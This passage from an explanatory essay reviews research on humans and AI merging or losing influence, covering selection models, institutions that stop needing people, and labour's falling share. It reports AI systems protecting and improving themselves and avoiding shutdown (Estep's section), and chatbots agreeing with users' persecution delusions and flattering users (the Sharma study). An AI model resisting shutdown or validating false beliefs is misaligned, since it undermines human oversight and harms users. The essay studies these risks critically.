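| 40% of the time | 79-fold |
| Always | 38-fold |

Selection favours a lineage that helps 40% of the time, because helping works as insurance. But if people cannot tell the copies apart and restore 40% of them at random, the lineage that never helps does best, growing 205-fold. Helping also loses its value as insurance once AI can repair itself.

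Lo and Zhao also find a weakness on the human side. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, and people who don't check may share the benefits anyway, so the checking can die out. Even when some helpful behaviour survives, there may be too little of it to stop human numbers from falling. But in their model, as long as AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, and under their assumptions AI cannot then drive people to extinction.

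Lo and Zhao find that good behaviour established by restrictions can erode once the restrictions end, which conflicts with Rainey's hope that a partnership would outlast its scaffold. The difference is that people and AI systems reproduce separately in Lo and Zhao's work, whereas Rainey's pairs reproduce together. An inheritance law would have to tie people and AI systems together very tightly before anyone could safely repeal it.

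Some researchers use "individual" in senses that do not involve reproduction. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, modelled a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings as players in a game. They measured how information flowed between them and found that the person and chatbot could form an individual under an information-based definition. This result concerns how closely the two interact, and such a pair could last only an afternoon and leave no descendants.

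Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks when a person and an AI would think as one, and argues that dependence does not settle this question either. A driver may depend on a navigation system that is entirely outside the driver's mind. Shi's strongest level of integration would require a shared memory of events that both partners could use and correct, so that the person's recollections changed the AI's record and that record changed what the person later recalled. Nobody has shown that any human–AI pair has reached this level.

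### What people might lose

Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that a union with AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He said many earlier transitions reduced the autonomy of their parts but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. He is right that losing autonomy is not always bad, since people already give up some of it to live under laws. But stability benefits the whole and may not help the parts. Unlike mitochondria, people have wishes that a larger individual could frustrate, so they could be miserable even in a successful union.

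Rainey is more worried in his 2026 paper. He argues that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition, and that the lineage that starts a union may not end up controlling it. Selection would favour whichever partner was better at coordinating the whole, regardless of which had invented the other. People could then become as essential and as subordinate as mitochondria. His argument depends on a union forming, but people could begin to lose autonomy earlier, in companies that keep only compliant workers.

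Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards cooperation with AI while keeping human agency. If Rainey is right about past transitions, people can do both only if they stop before humans and AI become a single individual.

Other researchers find the prospect of a union more attractive. In September 2026 a working group met at the Santa Fe Institute to discuss symbiogenesis, in which organisms merge to form new kinds of organism, as an alternative to seeing AI as either a master or a tool. One of its organisers, James Evans of the University of Chicago, calls the approach promising in the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* Google, which sells AI, paid for part of the meeting.

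Rainey warns that people could overlook a transition because AI first appears as an ordinary tool. A law that made children inherit their parents' AI would be hard to miss, but a company that opened a new branch by copying its AI and hiring some staff would attract much less attention, because companies open branches every day.

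## Social institutions that no longer need people

The companies Rainey describes would replace workers who resisted AI but would still need other workers, while later institutions might not need any. Firms, states and cultures also vary, pass on traits and compete, and every successful one so far has depended on people's work, taxes or attention. In 2025 a group of researchers argued that people could lose influence over all of them without any AI system trying to take it. They make a good case that institutions would serve people less well once those institutions no longer needed people. Their further claim, that the loss would be worldwide and permanent, is weaker because it depends on how fiercely institutions compete and how people respond.

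### How war spread institutions

Large states rely on institutions such as professional civil services and schools for officials. These are expensive, and any one province does better if the others pay for them, so their spread needs explaining. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tested whether war was the reason. They divided a map of Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide and put an independent community on each farmed square. Every community had a list of such institutions, each present or absent. Left alone, communities lost these institutions far more often than they gained them.

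The communities then fought one another. States with more squares and more of the institutions were more likely to win, and a defeated square sometimes adopted the winner's institutions. Military technology made adoption more likely. In the simulation, this technology started along the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where horse-riding nomads lived, and spread from there, as chariots and cavalry had.

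The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where large states stood between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Without the effect of military technology, it explained only 16%. The simulated institutions met Lewontin's conditions because they varied between communities, lasted over time and spread when communities won wars. The people of a conquered square could survive while their institutions disappeared.

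However, the historical data show where large states were but not which institutions they had, so they test the mechanism only indirectly. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) adds some support, comparing 17 possible causes and finding that warfare and agriculture were the main ones. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* points out that societies have also shrunk and become simpler, and that people often fail to design institutions that solve their problems.

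War favoured institutions that were good at organising people, whether or not those people were happy. But rulers depended on their people for soldiers and food, so those who ruined their people also weakened themselves. AI could remove this limit if it let rulers fight wars and produce food without people.

### Six claims about losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

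1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly just because institutions rely on human work and thought.
3. If institutions rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI could be better at earning those rewards.
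5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so people who lose influence over one can lose it over the rest.
6. If these losses add up, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and attention. A factory owner who doesn't care about his workers still has to pay them enough to come back the next day. Kulveit and colleagues think this effect is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

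### An economy with few workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. These shares overlap because the first measures GDP by what is bought and the second by who earns the income. In this economy, people mostly work to make things for other people. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has wages too.

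Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for nearly all mental work, including whatever new tasks appear. Companies would have reasons to prefer AI even at the same price, because it can work all night and be copied instantly, and employers wouldn't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers short of skilled workers and make AI even more attractive.

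People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6% while the economy grows twentyfold. Workers' total income doubles, but companies earn a much smaller share of their money from workers and have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the price of land also rose twentyfold, the doubled income would buy only a tenth as much land. People who could not afford land, energy or food would be absolutely disempowered, even in a rich economy.

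Wages might collapse with as little warning as the demand for working horses did. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do everything.

### Culture that does not need human hosts

Like Solé and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues point out that cultural ideas have so far needed living people to survive. They add that this limited how harmful the ideas could become. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. An AI system could go on preaching their beliefs after the last Shaker died, and other AI systems could act on them.

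Ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out with them, but this has never protected people much from ideas that only make them miserable. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, and it lasted because it did not stop families from having children. AI would remove even this limited protection, because institutions would no longer need people to keep them going.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural variant that machines reproduce easily. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text became training material for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so the case is better evidence that machines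 can preserve a cultural trait than that they can select one. Companies also usually adjust their public models to prevent such behaviour.

AI is already good enough to compete with people for an audience. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers could not tell AI-written poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher. Chatbots can also offer more patience and affection than most people receive from one another. Human culture need not fade as a result. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

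Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture is where people are least likely to notice a loss, because people whose values have shifted simply want different things, while workers know when they have lost a job. He describes three roles that AI could take over: making culture, choosing which parts of it reach people, and talking through people's beliefs with them. He wants regulators to measure how much of each role people still fill, and to review AI products when any measure falls sharply.

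Measuring who makes and selects culture is sensible because it can detect changes that people don't notice, but it cannot show that a change is bad. Parents, schools and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and some of the resulting changes, such as the decline of support for slavery, were improvements.

### States that do not need taxpayers

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need helped make states more responsive. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

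Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of AI systems might obey whoever controlled it, and a government could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but voters would have fewer ways to resist if a government ignored the result.

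Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for states that depend little on their citizens' taxes. Most of these states rely on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, expects governments that come to rely on AI taxes to likewise have less reason to look after their citizens. It urges governments to pass a token tax early, before this happens.

The paper also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on health care, schools and public jobs. These two countries are better examples of people losing influence than of people losing income, since Saudis cannot vote out their rulers, however well those rulers provide for them. Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained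 one, though it still taxes its workers heavily. Oil wealth seems to make it easier for rulers to ignore people, but it does not force an established democracy to do so.

### How one loss leads to another

People often count on one institution to correct another, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that earned most of a country's income from AI could do this on a much larger scale.

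Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry. But everyone would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them for taxes.

Institutions could stop needing people even if no AI system sought power and every system did exactly what its user asked. A manager uses AI to cut costs, a minister uses it to keep up with a rival country, and a lonely person uses it for company.

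### Competition or incentives

The paper makes two arguments, which support different parts of its conclusion. The incentive argument is that institutions that do not need people have less reason to serve them. The evolutionary argument is that institutions that keep people involved lose out to those that do not, much as Hendrycks expects careful developers to lose out to careless ones.

In the evolutionary argument, a company can lose ground to faster-growing rivals without going bankrupt. For example, two companies might start at the same size. One has people approve every important decision and grows by 3% a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 6%. After 50 years, the first company would be more than four times its original size, but its share of their combined business would have fallen from half to about 19%.

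Even a world government with no rivals could neglect people it did not need, because it would have less incentive to look after them. Competition is much less dangerous while institutions still need healthy and skilled people, since rivalry then gives institutions some reason to look after them. Once that need is gone, competition might leave even well-meaning leaders unable to prevent the neglect.

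Competition puts more pressure on some institutions than on others. Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years, so selection among companies is strong. Conquest selected among states during the three thousand years that Turchin and colleagues simulated, but very few states have permanently disappeared through conquest since 1945. A country that chose slower growth and more human control would probably survive, especially if it had strong allies.

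Governments do copy rivals they fear, however. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 paper that among competing states "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This fits weapons but fits most other policy poorly, since countries of similar wealth still differ greatly in their taxes, working hours and welfare systems. At least for states, then, the conclusion depends more on the argument from incentives than on the argument from competition. That is somewhat encouraging, because a country cannot abolish its rivals but can change many incentives by law.

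### People who acquire power for AI

Preston Estep, of the Mind First Foundation in Massachusetts, also thinks people could hand over control without any AI plotting to take it. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) starts from instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI with almost any fixed goal would try to avoid shutdown, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help with most goals. Estep objects that today's language models have no fixed goal of their own and serve the passing goals of millions of users.

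But the companies that own the models already do most of these things for them. They guard the models against theft and copying, improve them, and obtain the chips and electricity they run on. Estep expects that as companies delegate more of this work to AI, the AI will take over protecting and improving the models. He compares this to a car with a self-driving system and a steering wheel. The system learns from the driver and gradually does more of the driving, until the wheel no longer works. His main example is Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the new code.

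Kulveit and colleagues consider whole societies, in which people could lose influence even if AI never acquired any aims. Estep focuses on the companies that control AI, and he expects the systems themselves to acquire the companies' urge to protect and expand them. This last step has the least support. Oil companies guard their wells without the wells acquiring any wish to survive. Unlike a well, AI can do the guarding, but a system that protects a company's computers because it was instructed to might also shut down when instructed.

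Estep wants people to merge with AI, and suggests that the major AI systems could merge with one another to end the competition between them. A single combined system would have no rivals to outgrow, but people would have no alternative if it served them badly, and it would not need their work any more than separate systems would.

### What people hand over to chatbots

The best data on people giving up their judgement to AI come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make important personal decisions for them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

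Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

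Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases daily.

These rates are approximate. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so some "severe" cases might be moderate. Sharma and colleagues probably also missed some harm, since many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

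In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who left ratings could explain this. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a chatbot mainly on user ratings could therefore make it more disempowering, just as users' approval helped make ChatGPT more flattering in 2025.

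Still, someone who lets a chatbot write their love letters has not lost the vote or their wages. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between such reliance and the loss of political or economic power, though their data do not test it. In their account, teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

### Labour's falling share

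Labour's share of income is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues are worried about, and it has fallen in the United States. Indeed's Hiring Lab puts it at about 65% of non-farm business output in the early 1950s. By the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8%, according to Fortune (2026). The official figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A closely related series in FRED's *Business Sector* (2026) fell further in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%.

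A broader measure gives a similar result. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of national income this year, for the first time since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different measure, described labour's share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, but that stability now looks doubtful.

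AI may have contributed to the recent fall in labour's share, but it cannot explain most of the long decline, which GDN Online attributes to older causes such as weaker trade unions and globalisation. The share has dropped faster in the past year than its long-run average, but quarterly figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them. They changed the figure for the first quarter of 2026, for example, from 54.1% to 53.7%. A falling share also doesn't show that companies need workers less, because they may be keeping more of what workers produce. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's own share of GDP separately, which would help distinguish these explanations.

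### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that all the scenario's feedback loops make matters worse and that people in it hardly fight back. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opposition to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their laws and welfare systems differ so much.

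He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI development, even if superintelligence never arrives. Warning about disempowerment could help prevent it in this way.

People would probably resist, as Jedlička says, but resistance does not always work. In 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime, and the Luddites lost. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought the Swing rioters did better, keeping threshing machines off many farms for years. The striking writers won limits on AI because studios could not make enough new programmes without them. A strike by people whom AI had already replaced would have no such effect, so people have more power to resist before AI takes over their work than after.

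Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be quiet and uniform, but a violent and uneven decline could also end in disempowerment.

### Whether institutions ever served people well

Another objection is that institutions were never well aligned. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions. Once they accounted for the wishes of rich people and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, so ordinary people often got what they wanted anyway.

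Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that institutions serve people better now than they would if they did not need people. Gilens and Page's result may even support this argument. If voting has less influence than people suppose, then governments' need for ordinary people's work and taxes may explain more of what they do for them, and AI could reduce that need.

### Votes, shares and laws

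People might keep their influence through politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on how to hold AI agents liable, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Pensioners show that this can work. Most no longer have jobs, but they vote in large numbers, and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. However, pensioners live in states that still need other people's work, and those workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to retire too.

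Ownership is less reliable. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A family's wealth can grow while its share of the economy shrinks. If its property grew by 5% a year in an economy that grew by 20%, after 20 years the family would have only 7% of its original share. A fund that owned a stake in every company would keep up better, but poorer households own almost no shares.

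*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which people lose both protections. Robots become legal persons and do nearly all valuable work, so only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, because they own robots. People become a minority of voters, but this could happen only if legislators gave robots the vote, and they could refuse. People could also lose influence if ministers and judges came to rely on AI advice. That would be harder to prevent because no single law would bring it about.

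People can rely on AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to recover it. By that standard, a government that lets AI run its tax office has lost little if it can still change the rules, replace the system and check the results, but it would have lost much more if no people knew how to collect taxes.

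Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways for people to keep such options open. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI income to pay for human work. Citizens could use AI delegates to argue for their interests at the speed of other AI systems. But the researchers think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They regard limits on AI as mostly temporary because, like Hendrycks's safeguards, the limits put whoever adopts them alone at a disadvantage, and companies have reasons to evade them. An international agreement would reduce both problems, and governments have more reason to negotiate one while they still depend on their citizens' taxes.
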